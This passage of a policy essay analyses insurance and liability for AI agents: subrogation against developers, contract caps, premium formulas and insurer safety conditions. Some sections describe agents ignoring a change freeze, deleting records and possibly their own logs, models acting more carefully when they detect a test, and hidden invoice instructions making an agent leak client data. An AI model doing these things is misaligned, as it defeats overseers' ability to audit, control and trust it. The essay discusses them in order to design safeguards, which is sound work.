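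The fifth clause addresses a weakness in the British plans. The government proposed keeping vehicle data for 39 months, only three months longer than the usual time limit for an injury claim. APIL warned that the data could disappear soon after a case began, or before an injured child was old enough to sue. People harmed by AI agents may also take longer to notice a loss. The time limit for their claims should start when they discover the loss, and four years may turn out to be too short.

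### Two claims under the rule

The self-employed bookkeeper from the previous section uses an agent to pay clients' bills. A thief sends an invoice that copies a regular supplier's but gives a new account number. The bookkeeper approves the account, and the agent sends $40,000 of a client's money. The bank recovers $5,000.

Under a law copied from the 2018 Act, the client would receive nothing, because the loss is neither an injury nor damage to property, the bookkeeper was monitoring the agent, and the agent arguably did what it was told. Under the draft rule, the insurer owes $35,000 because the agent made the payment and the money belonged to someone else. If the client had ignored the real supplier's warning about forged invoices, a reduction of a fifth would bring that to $28,000. Morgan's objection applies here, because the client might have had no claim if the bookkeeper had checked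 the invoice carefully and paid it by hand.

In the second case, an accounting firm tells its agent to clear out duplicate files. The agent deletes five years of a client's sales records, along with the backup. Rebuilding them from bank statements costs $30,000. The client also loses a $200,000 order because it cannot show its accounts to a lender.

The insurer pays the $30,000. The client can still sue the firm over the lost order, but the client must rely on its contract or prove negligence, and the contract may exclude such losses. The agent could also have deleted the record of its actions, so the rule requires the firm to keep that record where the agent can't access it.

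### Signs that the rule is failing

If fault no longer matters, insurers have more reason to dispute causation. The accounting firm's insurer might argue that the files were already corrupt. The retailer's insurer might argue that thieves got the bank details from some other company's leak, which would be hard for 800 customers to disprove. Insurers should therefore have to report how long they take to pay and why they refuse claims. If refusals over causation rise and payments take as long as they do in negligence cases, the rule has only replaced disputes over fault with disputes over causation. The legislator could then presume causation whenever the leak came before the theft and involved the same details.

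Another sign would be many agents starting to "draft" payments that a clerk releases with one click, which would take them outside the rule. Insurers might also label the cost of restoring data as lost profit. Frequent gaps in the logs would suggest that deployers, especially those with too little money for the insurer to recover from them, found it cheaper to lose evidence than to keep it.

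## Recovering the money from the developer

In the opening example, the retailer's insurer paid $1 million to customers and recovered $600,000 from the software firm. The example left out the retailer's contract with the firm. A typical software contract might have limited the insurer's recovery to a year's fees. The proposal relies on recovery to give developers a reason to fix their products, so a legislator has to decide whether these contracts should bind the insurer.

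### Two rights of recovery

Under ordinary subrogation, the insurer takes over its policyholder's rights against the party at fault, along with any limits on those rights. If the retailer pays the software firm $30,000 a year and their contract caps the firm's liability at twelve months' fees, the insurer can recover at most $30,000 of the $1 million it paid out. Some contracts also contain a waiver of subrogation, in which the customer agrees that its insurer will not pursue the supplier at all.

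Section 5 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* gives motor insurers a different right. Once a judgment, arbitration award or enforceable agreement has fixed what the insurer owes the victim, anyone else liable to the victim "is under the same liability" to the insurer. The manufacturer's contract with the car's owner does not affect that liability, because the victim never agreed to the contract.

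Suppose the cyclist in Leeds accepts £50,000 from the insurer to avoid a long argument, although the manufacturer owed her £62,000. The insurer can claim £62,000 from the manufacturer but must pass the extra £12,000 on to her. The schedule to the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* gives the insurer two years from the settlement to sue.

A right modelled on section 5 could put far more pressure on agent developers, but only for some losses. This table uses invented claims and assumes the $30,000 cap.

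| What the insurer has paid for | Ordinary subrogation | Right modelled on section 5 |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million to a tenant burned after an agent switched off a fire alarm | At most $30,000 | Whatever the developer owed the tenant, up to $2 million |
| $400,000 of a client's money that an accounting firm's agent sent to a thief | At most $30,000 | Probably nothing |
| $1 million that thieves took after an agent leaked bank details | At most $30,000 | Depends on data-protection law |

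The second row shows the weakness of section 5, which gives the insurer nothing if the victim had no claim against the developer. The client suffered a pure economic loss and had no dealings with the developer, so a court would probably reject a negligence claim. The British Act largely avoids this problem by leaving such losses out, but the draft rule in the previous section covers misdirected payments, so the problem would arise often.

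Under European and British data-protection law, a company that handles personal data for another business can be directly liable to the people whose data it handles if it breaks its own duties under that law. In the United States, victims' rights vary more from state to state.

A legislator could close both gaps with a sixth clause in the draft rule:

6. An insurer that has paid for a covered loss may recover from a developer the share caused by the developer's fault or by a defect in its product. The developer may not rely on a contract with the deployer, or on the victim's inability to sue.

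The objection is that the clause would make developers pay for financial losses that courts normally refuse to make strangers pay for. An insurer could claim only what it had paid for listed losses, up to its policy limits, but the total could still be enormous for a model that thousands of businesses use. Developers would also raise their prices, because a supplier that charges $30,000 a year has not priced in a $1 million claim. Some deployers might prefer to keep the low price and pay more for insurance.

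### What the insurer has to prove

The insurer can rely on contract, negligence or product liability. A contract claim requires proof of a broken promise, not of carelessness. In its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. A model can match its documentation and still send money to a thief. Many suppliers don't promise even this. Mack reported in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* that 17 percent of a sample of AI contracts contained such a warranty, compared with 42 percent of online software contracts generally.

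A negligence claim might rest on the developer's failure to run a safety test that its competitors ran, but courts have not yet settled how much testing is enough.

A product liability claim avoids the question of whether the developer took reasonable care, but an agent may not count as a product. American courts usually treat standalone software as a service, according to Haykel, although this may be starting to change. Goudkamp thinks it is an open question whether software is a product under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987.

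### The new European rules

The text of EU Directive 2024/2853 published by the Council of the EU defines software as a product, but excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless it was used only for business, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Only people, not companies, can claim for their own losses, but an insurer that has taken over a person's rights may bring that person's claim. A statute that makes the insurer pay first should therefore state that the insurer takes over those rights when it pays.

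These rules would help the insurer that paid the burned tenant. They would not help the retailer's insurer, because the directive does not cover stolen money. They also would not help a business whose sales records an agent deleted. The directive will probably matter more once agents control more physical equipment.

Where it does apply, several of its rules favour the claimant:

- A developer cannot limit its liability to the victim by contract, and national law cannot cap it.
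- The developer stays liable for defects that its later updates introduce, such as the software firm's Friday update.
- If a faulty component causes the damage, the victim can claim the whole loss from either the component's maker or the company that built it into a product. A language model inside an agent would probably count as a component.
- A court presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose evidence that it has to disclose, or if the product lacks logging that the law requires.
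- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect was likely. The directive mentions having to explain the inner workings of an AI system as an example.

Developers escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. An AI company might well use this defence when a model does something that no known test would have revealed. Member states may remove the defence for particular types of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest.

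The directive also lets a small software firm and a manufacturer that builds the firm's code into its product agree that the manufacturer will not seek repayment from the firm. This protects young companies, but a manufacturer's insurer that relied on ordinary subrogation would also lose the right to seek repayment.

### What AI suppliers' contracts allow

Outside those rules, how much an insurer can recover often depends on the contract. OpenAI's agreement caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The cap does not apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct, unpaid fees or indemnities (promises to cover another party's liability to outsiders). The agreement also excludes most claims for indirect losses, such as lost profits. That exclusion was still in place in August 2026, according to a copy kept by ConductAtlas.

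Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain a similar twelve-month cap, which expressly applies to negligence and strict product liability. They also exclude compensation for lost data.

Liability caps are common outside AI too. Mack found them in 88 percent of AI contracts and 81 percent of online software contracts generally. Common Paper, which sells contract software, reports that 96 percent of online software contracts in 2026 set the cap at one times the fees. But a year's fees may be tiny compared with the harm an agent can do. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that even large companies often accept terms from AI suppliers that they would refuse from anyone else, because there are so few suppliers.

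The main exception is for intellectual property. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to cover customers against claims that their models' output infringes someone's copyright or similar rights, and neither applies its liability cap to that promise, though the law firm Honigman found that most AI suppliers do cap their indemnities. The intellectual property promises would not help a customer after a leak of bank details or a fire.

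Indemnities can also protect the developer, as in OpenAI's agreement, which makes the customer cover third-party claims relating to applications the customer has built. Suppose the software firm built its refund agent under similar terms, and the retailer's insurer claimed against the model developer under a right like the one in section 5. The model developer could pass the bill to the software firm, whose own contract might let it pass the bill to the retailer. The retailer would then be paying a claim brought by its own insurer. Goudkamp notes that a similar claim under the British Act, against a person the insurer covers, would be pointless or would fail. A legislator who wants insurers to recover from developers would have to override these indemnities as well as the caps.

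### When a claim is worth bringing

Even an insurer with a good legal right will sue only if it expects to recover more than it spends. Let L be the loss it has paid for, s the developer's share of responsibility, p the chance of winning and c the cost of the case. Suing makes sense if:

s × p × L > c

In an invented example, the developer bears 60 percent of the responsibility, the insurer has a 50 percent chance of both winning in court and collecting the money, and the case costs $300,000. The insurer can expect to recover 30 cents for every dollar it has paid, so only losses above $1 million are worth pursuing. After legal costs, it would expect to gain $600,000 on a $3 million loss and to lose $60,000 on an $800,000 loss.

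A liability cap can make suing not worthwhile, however large the loss. The insurer can win no more than the cap and has only an even chance of winning, so a case that costs $300,000 is worth bringing only if the cap exceeds $600,000. If the cap is one year's fees, the deployer would have to spend more than $600,000 a year with the supplier.

Whether a claim is worth pursuing also depends on who pays the legal costs. In the United States each side usually pays its own lawyers, while in England the loser generally pays most of the winner's costs. If each side spends $300,000 and the loser pays everything, a claimant with an even chance of winning has an expected cost of $300,000, the same as if each side paid its own costs. With an 80 percent chance of winning, the expected cost falls to $120,000, and any loss above $250,000 is worth pursuing. If each side paid its own costs, the threshold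 for the same case would be $625,000.

Small losses are harder to recover. An insurer that has paid a $5,000 claim can expect to recover $1,500, so it would never spend $300,000 on a case. A thousand such losses with the same cause add up to $5 million. If one insurer can pursue them all in one case, it can expect to recover $1.5 million. But if the claims are split evenly among ten insurers, each can expect to recover only $150,000, and none will sue unless they cooperate.

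Contracts can also prevent an insurer from recovering money from the developer. Anthropic's terms send disputes to arbitration, bar customers from joining class actions and forbid them to transfer their rights without consent. A court might not treat subrogation as a forbidden transfer, but an insurer relying on its policyholders' contracts would have to argue that. A right of recovery based on the victims' claims would avoid these terms, since the victims never accepted them.

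Another solution is to settle claims through cheaper arbitration. American motor insurers already settle many claims against each other through an industry arbitration service. If a similar service for AI agents cost $500 per claim, any loss above about $1,700 would be worth pursuing with the same odds of success, so insurers could pursue $5,000 losses individually.

Pooling also affects whether developers fix their products. In the earlier example with 1,000 deployers, a $1 million fix would have prevented $25,000 of harm a year for each deployer. An insurer covering 40 of them would do no more than break even by suing, and one covering fewer would not sue. If one insurer covered 300 deployers, the developer could expect to pay it $2.25 million a year, so the fix would be cheaper. A market split among many small insurers might therefore put no pressure on developers to fix their products.

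### Separating the model's error from the deployer's settings

The 60 percent share is the hardest number in the formula to establish. A model can misread an invoice, but the deployer may also have given it vague instructions or more access than it needed. Suppliers' terms give suppliers a reason to blame the deployer. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for supervising agents appropriately and for what the agents do on their behalf. Anthropic's terms make the customer responsible for deciding whether a person should review the model's output.

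Investigators would start with the agent's logs. They would then repeat the task many times, because the same model can give different answers to the same request. They could also run the model without the deployer's instructions, tools or stored data. If it makes the same mistake, the deployer's setup is unlikely to be the cause. But if it doesn't, the model could still be at fault, since some weaknesses appear only when a model has tools or a long set of instructions.

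It is more informative to change one part at a time. Suppose an agent sometimes pays the wrong supplier, and investigators test it with two versions of the model and two sets of permissions. These are the invented error rates:

| | Earlier version of the model | Version in use on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings | 1% | 7% |
| Deployer's settings | 3% | 21% |

The new model and the deployer's settings together add 20 percentage points to the error rate. If investigators change the settings first, the error rate rises by 2 points, and changing the model then adds 18. If they change the model first, the rate rises by 6 points, and changing the settings then adds 14. Averaging each one's contribution across the two orders attributes 12 points to the model and 8 to the settings, or 60 and 40 percent. Economists call this average the Shapley value.

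Insurers and developers could agree to use such a formula for small claims. It would be less suitable for large ones, because it divides the loss according to what caused the accident, regardless of who was at fault. If the developer's manual had recommended the deployer's settings, for example, a court might reasonably hold the developer responsible for the whole loss.

None of these tests is possible if the old model no longer exists. OpenAI's agreement lets the company update its services and requires it to notify customers only if an update materially reduces what the services can do. An insurer with two years to sue could easily find that the developer had already withdrawn the model. The draft rule makes deployers keep their logs for four years, and it should make developers keep each version available for testing for the same period. Developers would also need to record when they changed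 a model and which customers received each version.

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. This could conflict with the draft rule's 30-day deadline for paying victims, so the insurer should pay first and finish the investigation afterwards.

The deployer has to cooperate with that investigation, although it may depend on the supplier it is helping to blame. One way to encourage cooperation is to let the deployer get back some of its deductible when the insurer recovers money from the supplier.

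### When one insurer covers both sides

Suppose the same insurer had covered both the retailer and the software firm. The $600,000 it recovered on the retailer's policy would have come out of its own policy for the firm, and the insurer would also have paid the lawyers. Dropping the claim would save the insurer money, but the software firm would keep a clean claims record and the retailer would pay a higher premium for the firm's mistake. The retailer could also lose its chance to recover the $200,000 it still owed its customers after the insurance paid out.

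This could happen often if only a few insurers cover AI agents. A legislator could require the insurer to tell both customers about the conflict and have an independent assessor divide the responsibility. The insurer would then use that division when it set each customer's next premium, even though no money changed hands. The retailer should also be free to sue for its own uninsured losses.

An insurer might also hesitate to sue a developer that is not its customer if it depends on that developer for data. Trout and colleagues want insurers to work with the largest model developers to track how policyholders use AI and whether their safeguards are working. The data could help insurers price policies.

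### Whether recovery is needed

There seem to be no public figures on how often motor insurers recover money from car manufacturers. Insurers could not use section 5 while the official list of vehicles was empty, so it could not produce any figures. Goudkamp suspects that insurers will mostly use it against other drivers, whose British insurers can pay, and less often against manufacturers, which may be based overseas or part of a complicated corporate group.

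Manufacturers also seem hard to sue successfully in the United States. Haykel reports that Uber and Tesla escaped liability in most of the early lawsuits over automated driving. In August 2025, a jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system, the first American verdict of its kind. These lawsuits are only indirect evidence of how insurers would fare, since insurers may have better lawyers and more patience than an injured driver. Still, there is no evidence in the record that the threat of recovery has made cars safer.

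Insurers could instead charge more to cover agents built on riskier models. If deployers using one model cost an insurer $3,000 a year in claims and similar deployers using another cost $2,000, the insurer could offer users of the second a discount of up to $1,000. Nobody would need to prove why the first model caused more losses, and liability caps would not apply. The first model's developer might then improve it to keep customers.

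This would work badly where deployers had little choice. The retailer bought a finished refund agent and did not choose the model inside it. A $1,000 discount also would not persuade a firm to switch to a safer model that saved it $50,000 less in wages. And insurers might need years of claims to detect a difference between two models, and the developers could have replaced both by then.

Premiums also respond slowly to sudden mistakes. If an insurer sets its price in January, it cannot account for a careless update in June. But a developer that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to test the update before releasing it.

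## Setting the premium for an agent

An insurer that wants to charge more for riskier agents has to estimate what each one will cost in claims. Motor insurers start with records of millions of accidents, but insurers of agents have very few such records, so they will have to rely on tests and on logs of what agents do. Both can be badly misleading about rare accidents.

### Why past claims are a poor guide

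Zhu notes in *Insurance of Agentic AI* (2026) that public data on agents' losses are still limited. Public incident databases also rarely give an incident's cost in dollars, according to Trout and colleagues, so most of the useful figures will be in insurers' private files.

Insurers will get more claims data, but it will quickly go out of date. If an insurer collects claims for a year, analyses them for three months and then sells a one-year policy, the oldest claims will be 27 months old when the policy ends. The developer may have replaced the agent's model several times by then.

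The cost of a claim is easier to estimate than its likelihood. Stolen bank details do the same damage whether an agent or a clerk leaked them, so Trout and colleagues would estimate the cost from ordinary data breaches and other human mistakes. Insurers cannot estimate the likelihood this way, because a clerk's error rate is a poor guide to an agent's.

Zhu points out that cyber insurers also built their market before they had much claims history, using scenarios and estimates of exposure. But their results varied widely. Among the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups in 2020, the share of premiums spent on claims was 74 percentage points higher for the worst-performing quarter of groups than for the best, according to Trout and colleagues. They credit the better insurers with choosing customers carefully and helping them improve security, though luck may explain some of the gap.

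### From a failure rate to a premium

Trout and colleagues propose this formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × correlated losses) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of a claim, exposure is the amount of work the agent does, and probability is the chance of a claim per unit of work. The next three terms adjust the price for the agent's design and safeguards, its industry, and the chance that many policyholders will claim at the same time. Trout's company sells insurance for agents, so it gains if buyers and regulators believe that insurers can price the risk.

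Suppose the online retailer's refund agent handles a million conversations a year. All the figures here are invented.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outcomes | 1,000,000 conversations × 2 per 100,000 | 20 |
| Claims | 20 × 5% | 1 |
| Expected loss | 1 × $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Adjusted loss | $8,000 × 1.5 for sector × 1.25 for correlated losses | $15,000 |
| Premium | $15,000 ÷ (1 − 0.25) | $20,000 |

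The system factor is 1, so it does not change the premium. The 25 percent covers the insurer's running costs as well as its profit, although the published formula lists only profit. The factor of 1.25 is used instead of a separate calculation of losses that affect many policyholders at once.

The formula multiplies its terms, so their errors compound. If the failure rate, the share of failures that become claims and the average claim could each be half or double the estimate, the right premium could be anywhere from $2,500 to $160,000.

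The average claim depends heavily on rare, very large claims. If 999 of every 1,000 claims cost $7,000 and one reached the retailer's $1 million policy limit, the average would be about $8,000. If one claim in 100 reached the limit, the average would be about $17,000 and the premium about $42,000. With one claim a year, it might take decades of the retailer's own claims to distinguish the two cases.

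Insurers can also count a safeguard twice. If the insurer measured the failure rate with a payment cap switched on, that rate already reflects the cap, and a further discount for the cap would make the premium too low.

Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40 percent based on engineers' safety reports, and that cyber insurers take up to 25 percent off for excellent security. A 25 percent discount would save the retailer $5,000, which might pay for a software filter but not for an employee to check refunds.

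### How much a clean test proves

Insurers that lack claims data can estimate an agent's failure rate by testing it. Trout and colleagues recommend performance evaluations, which run the agent on work like its real job and count how often it fails. They also recommend red teaming, in which testers attack the agent to see how much damage it could do. Tests can also reveal differences between two agents built on the same model.

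But measuring a failure rate of 2 in 100,000 takes a great many tests. If an agent fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives p of roughly 3/n, which statisticians use as an upper limit on the failure rate when they have seen no failures. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the insurer can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the refund agent would produce 1,000 harmful outcomes and 50 claims a year, for an expected loss of $400,000 and a premium of $1 million.

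An insurer would need about 150,000 tests without a failure to support the assumed rate of 2 failures in 100,000. An agent with exactly that rate would have only a 5 percent chance of passing them all, so the insurer would need more tests to allow for a few failures. At 50 cents each, 150,000 tests would cost $75,000, or nearly four times the premium. The software firm that built the agent could spread this cost over its customers, but it would have to repeat the tests after every important update, and the results might not apply to every customer because their settings differ.

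Insurers can learn more from each test by concentrating on difficult cases. Suppose the agent does harm only when two customers have similar names, which happens in one conversation in 50. The failure rate in those conversations is 1 in 1,000, so 3,000 clean tests of that kind would be enough. But the tester has to know in advance where the agent is likely to fail, and an update can create a weakness nobody thought to test. Trout and colleagues also recommend long conversations, because a model that refuses a bad request at first may comply by the tenth attempt.

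### When the model suspects a test

These calculations assume that an agent behaves the same way in a test as it does at work. A model that recognises a test might be more careful than usual. If it recognised 90 percent of the tests and never failed those, only 15,000 of the 150,000 clean tests would show how it behaves at work. The upper limit on the failure rate would then be 1 in 5,000, and the expected loss could be $80,000. If the model recognised every test, running more of them would not improve the estimate.

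Suspicion could also make test results too pessimistic, because a model that thinks the money is imaginary may take risks it would avoid with real customers. The same belief would be dangerous if the model held it during real work.

Regulators have had a similar problem with cars. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during the tests. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road.

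Insurers could make a similar comparison for agents by replaying real conversations, with the names changed, to a copy of the agent that cannot make payments, and comparing its mistakes with those in the deployer's logs. They would compare small errors, because serious failures are too rare. If the agent got 1 refund in 1,000 wrong in tests and 4 in 1,000 in deployment, the insurer would have good reason to raise its estimate of serious failures as well.

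After a year or two, insurers could also check whether agents with better test scores led to fewer claims for the same amount of work. If not, discounts for high scores would reward firms for passing tests that have little to do with safety.

### Pricing an agent by what it does

Xu and colleagues propose insuring each job separately, with a price based on the customer, the task and the agent's log of actions. A change to a file might be harmless at a firm that only looks up documents and disastrous at a bank, even if both use the same model.

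Each action gets a risk score:

action risk = irreversibility × (weighted sum of scope, uncertainty, timing and traceability)

Scope is how much the action affects, and traceability is how clearly the log would link the action to a loss. Irreversibility ranges from 0 for reading a file to 1 for a permanent deletion, with a completed payment at 0.9. Reading a file therefore adds no risk, no matter how uncertain the agent was.

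In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent corrects how a program reads dates and then updates a live database. Most of its ten actions only read files. The database update is the riskiest, with a score of 0.621 compared with an average of 0.070. The job's overall score is 0.290, a weighted average that gives 60 percent of the weight to the average score and 40 percent to the highest. A standard curve converts that into a 22.1 percent chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453.

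The premium is $12,324, which is the expected loss plus 5 percent, a $50 fee, and 30 percent of the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases. Few firms would pay that for one database update when an engineer could do a trial run on a copy, so the calculation is more useful as a warning to stop and check. The 22.1 percent figure comes from the curve's default settings, not from a count of failed updates.

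Xu and colleagues compared ways of setting premiums on a synthetic portfolio of 25,000 jobs. When everyone using the same product paid the same price, the average error was $17,700 per job. Also basing the price on the customer, task and log reduced the error to $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 a job, while financial firms received a subsidy of up to $55,000. If insurance were compulsory, the low-risk customers could avoid overpaying only by giving up their agents.

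The simulation was almost bound to favour logs. It drew a true chance of failure for each job, then used that number both to generate the log, with a little random noise, and to calculate the true expected loss. Real logs are much less informative. On 5,000 real coding logs, the score ranked a failed job above a successful one only about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The experiment also priced each job from its own completed log, whereas an insurer that sets a premium in advance has only the logs of earlier jobs.

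In an audit, an expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged. But the expert was checking suggested answers, which makes agreement more likely. The expert also fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss in only 54 percent of cases. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the audit does not confirm the size of the losses.

Researchers also tested a rule for intervening before a risky action, either by asking a person to review it or by confining the agent to a safe copy. The rule applied only when the expected saving in claims exceeded the cost of intervening. On 1,000 real coding logs, it led to intervention in 18.8 percent of jobs and reduced the average loss in the worst 5 percent of jobs by 72 percent, to about $3,100. Intervening whenever an agent used a dangerous type of tool affected 25.7 percent of jobs and left that average loss at about $5,000. Accurate pricing alone did not reduce these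 losses, because a premium only changes who pays for them.

The agents' actions in this test were real, but fixed rules set both the dollar losses and how much each intervention was assumed to prevent. The result is a good reason to try selective checks, but the 72 percent figure does not predict how much a retailer or bank would save.

More accurate prices did not keep the simulated insurer solvent either. When premiums included 30 percent of the average worst-case loss, as in the database example, they covered claims and costs in only 23.8 percent of simulations. Including the full loss raised that to 79.8 percent, but fewer customers bought cover. If insurance were compulsory, customers could not simply refuse it, so a regulator would have to judge whether a high premium reflected caution or excess profit.

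### Why the agent needs a defined job

Xu and colleagues hold that only agents in defined roles are insurable. A defined role has one type of task, limited permissions and logs that an insurer can compare with each other. Part of their argument is statistical. Leaving out constants, the number of past jobs an insurer needs is roughly:

n ≈ d ÷ Δ²

Here d is the number of log features the insurer has to consider, and Δ measures how much the customer's details and the log improve the estimate of cost. If a refund agent has 20 relevant features at each step and takes at most 50 steps, d is at most 1,000. A general assistant that can take on any task has no such limit. If the logs improve the estimate half as much, the insurer needs four times as many jobs.

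The paper also argues that, unless an agent has a defined role, a claims handler cannot check why the insurer put it in a particular risk class, and the customer cannot tell which activities the premium covers. The paper therefore excludes agents that explore freely, improve themselves or set new goals while they work.

The mathematics applies only to pricing from logs, so an insurer could still cover a general-purpose agent by setting a low policy limit or by basing the premium on the worst loss the agent's permissions allow. Such a policy would probably be expensive for what it covered, and a law that required high limits might in practice ban these agents.

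The register in the draft rule would help insurers check an agent's role. But insurers would also have to pay claims when an agent acted outside its registered role, so they would have to add something to every premium to cover that risk, even when the role looked narrow.

### Counting miles and claims for driverless cars

Insurers of driverless cars can at least measure risk by the mile. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, studied liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers.

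*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that those percentages come from nine damage claims and two injury claims. Human drivers would have had about 25 injury claims over the same distance, so the cars were clearly safer. But with only two injury claims, the true average could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 7, so a premium based on two could be less than a third of what the insurer needs.

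That 2024 study seems to be the latest based on claims, and newer research uses crash counts. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the IIHS, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million driverless miles.

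Waymo's cars hit other vehicles from behind 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were themselves hit from behind only 40 percent less often. The driver behind is usually liable, so a liability insurer can expect claims to fall by more than crashes.

Even crashes are hard to count consistently. Teoh and colleagues had to read incident descriptions and decide whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They consider this method unsustainable as the number of incidents grows. Insurers of agents would have to make similar judgments about what counts as a harmful outcome, and they would have no police reports for comparison.

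Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that Waymo has reached 271 million driverless miles and claims 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. NAMIC, an American insurers' association, still wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses and on repair costs before insurers price automated miles differently, according to Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*.

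Payouts may not fall in proportion to accidents. Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) reports an underwriter's warning that lower injury rates may not reduce robotaxi companies' liability losses in American courts. The "nuclear verdicts" in the title are extremely large jury awards. If juries also punish companies more harshly for an agent's mistake than for a clerk's, insurers that base premiums on data about human errors will charge too little.

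Jang shows how insurers can combine a short record with a wider average. The method, called credibility weighting, uses this formula:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

The weight Z rises towards 1 as the record grows. Jang applied this weighting to 648 Waymo crashes in four cities over about 116 million miles. Phoenix had 2.90 crashes per million miles, against an average of 5.59. Even with 47 million miles, Phoenix's own record received a weight of only 0.455, which gives an estimate of 4.37 crashes per million miles. Austin's record, with 7 million miles, received 0.115.

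Jang treats each software release as a sudden change in the risk of driverless cars, and a release can change an agent's risk in the same way. Moving to a new place adds uncertainty. For Boston, where Jang assumes no driverless record, the estimate ranges from 0.14 to 8.28 crashes per million miles. A retailer that deploys its first refund agent has no record either. Its insurer could start from the average for all refund agents and gradually give the retailer's own record more weight, but with about one claim a year this would take a long time.

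### What to charge for

Insurers have begun to price robots by the day and robotaxis by the mile (PYMNTS, *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile*, 2026). An agent that works in an office has no obvious equivalent unit. Insurers usually judge exposure by a company's revenue or size, which Trout and colleagues call crude. A firm that occasionally uses an agent to summarise documents could pay as much as one that runs thousands of customer-service agents. Trout and colleagues would prefer to measure use directly, for example by the amount of text the model processes.

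| Unit | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Company revenue | Already in the accounts | Ignores how much the agent does |
| Text processed | The model's provider can count it | A newsletter may use more text than a large payment |
| Conversations | Easy to understand | Includes harmless questions |
| Payments made | Close to one kind of harm | Misses leaks of private data |
| Private records the agent can read | Reflects the possible size of a leak | Does not change with use |

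The choice affects both fairness and safety. The retailer's $20,000 premium is 2 cents a conversation. If the agent also began answering a million questions a year about delivery times, a charge per conversation would double the premium, even though the agent would pay no more refunds.

A combination would probably work better. If the agent makes 100,000 refunds a year, the insurer could charge 12 cents per refund plus $8,000 a year for access to bank details, which again comes to $20,000. Answering questions about deliveries would then add nothing to the premium, and the retailer would save $8,000 a year by cutting off that access.

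Zhu would also make the agent's autonomy a main factor in the price. A refund could cost less to insure if a person had time to check it before approving it. The charge should also rise with the size of the payment, or a firm could reduce its premium by combining ten invoices into one large transfer.

The insurer could estimate the agent's activity for the year in advance and adjust the premium at the end, as workers' compensation insurers do with a firm's payroll. It would need figures that the deployer could not easily understate. A large AI company can count the text its model processes for each customer, but nobody does this for a self-employed bookkeeper who runs a downloaded model. The insurer could still use the bank statements of the bookkeeper's clients, which would list every payment the agent made.

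## Attaching safety conditions to the cover

A high premium makes a careless deployer pay for the risk, but an insurer can also try to prevent the loss. It can refuse to cover an agent that lacks basic safeguards, send auditors, charge less for better controls, monitor the agent during the policy and investigate after a claim. Insurers have used all these methods in other fields, though scholars disagree about how much they improved safety.

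### Four conditions for one agent

Suppose an accounting firm uses an agent to pay 20,000 supplier invoices a year for its clients. Before selling a policy, the insurer asks what the agent can do. Trout and colleagues describe a guideline called the "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three powers: processing material from outsiders, seeing private data, and sending messages or making important changes. An agent with all three could read a thief's instructions hidden in an invoice, look up a client's details and send them to the thief.

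The firm's agent needs all three to do its job, so the insurer sets four conditions.

The first condition is a cap of $10,000 per payment, with a daily limit of $40,000 on total payments to accounts the firm has never paid before. Without the daily limit, a thief could send many small invoices. If a fault went unnoticed for three days, at most $120,000 could go to new accounts. The bank should enforce the cap, because an agent can ignore an instruction, as Replit's coding agent did when told to freeze all changes. A firm with few assets has little financial reason to limit the size of an accident, so this condition could limit losses where the threat of a lawsuit would not.

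Second, a clerk must approve anything the firm cannot undo, such as a payment to a new account. Before approving such a payment, the clerk must call the supplier on a number already in the firm's records. If 2 percent of invoices name a new account, the clerk makes 400 calls a year. At six minutes a call and $50 an hour, these cost $2,000, whereas calling about every invoice would cost $100,000. If the 400 calls prevent $5,000 of claims, the insurer can take $3,000 off the premium and both sides gain. With the firm's consent, the insurer could also send it a few fake invoices each year. This would expose a clerk who approves everything without calling, a problem that a questionnaire would probably miss.

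The third condition concerns the agent's logs. The draft rule already requires the firm to keep them, but the insurer could add a monthly check that the stored copies open, to catch any gaps before an accident.

Fourth, the firm must tell the insurer when the agent's model changes and, before using the new version, run 500 old invoices through it with payments switched off. Suppliers do not always announce changes, so this condition can fairly apply only to changes the firm knows about. An urgent security fix should not have to wait for the test.

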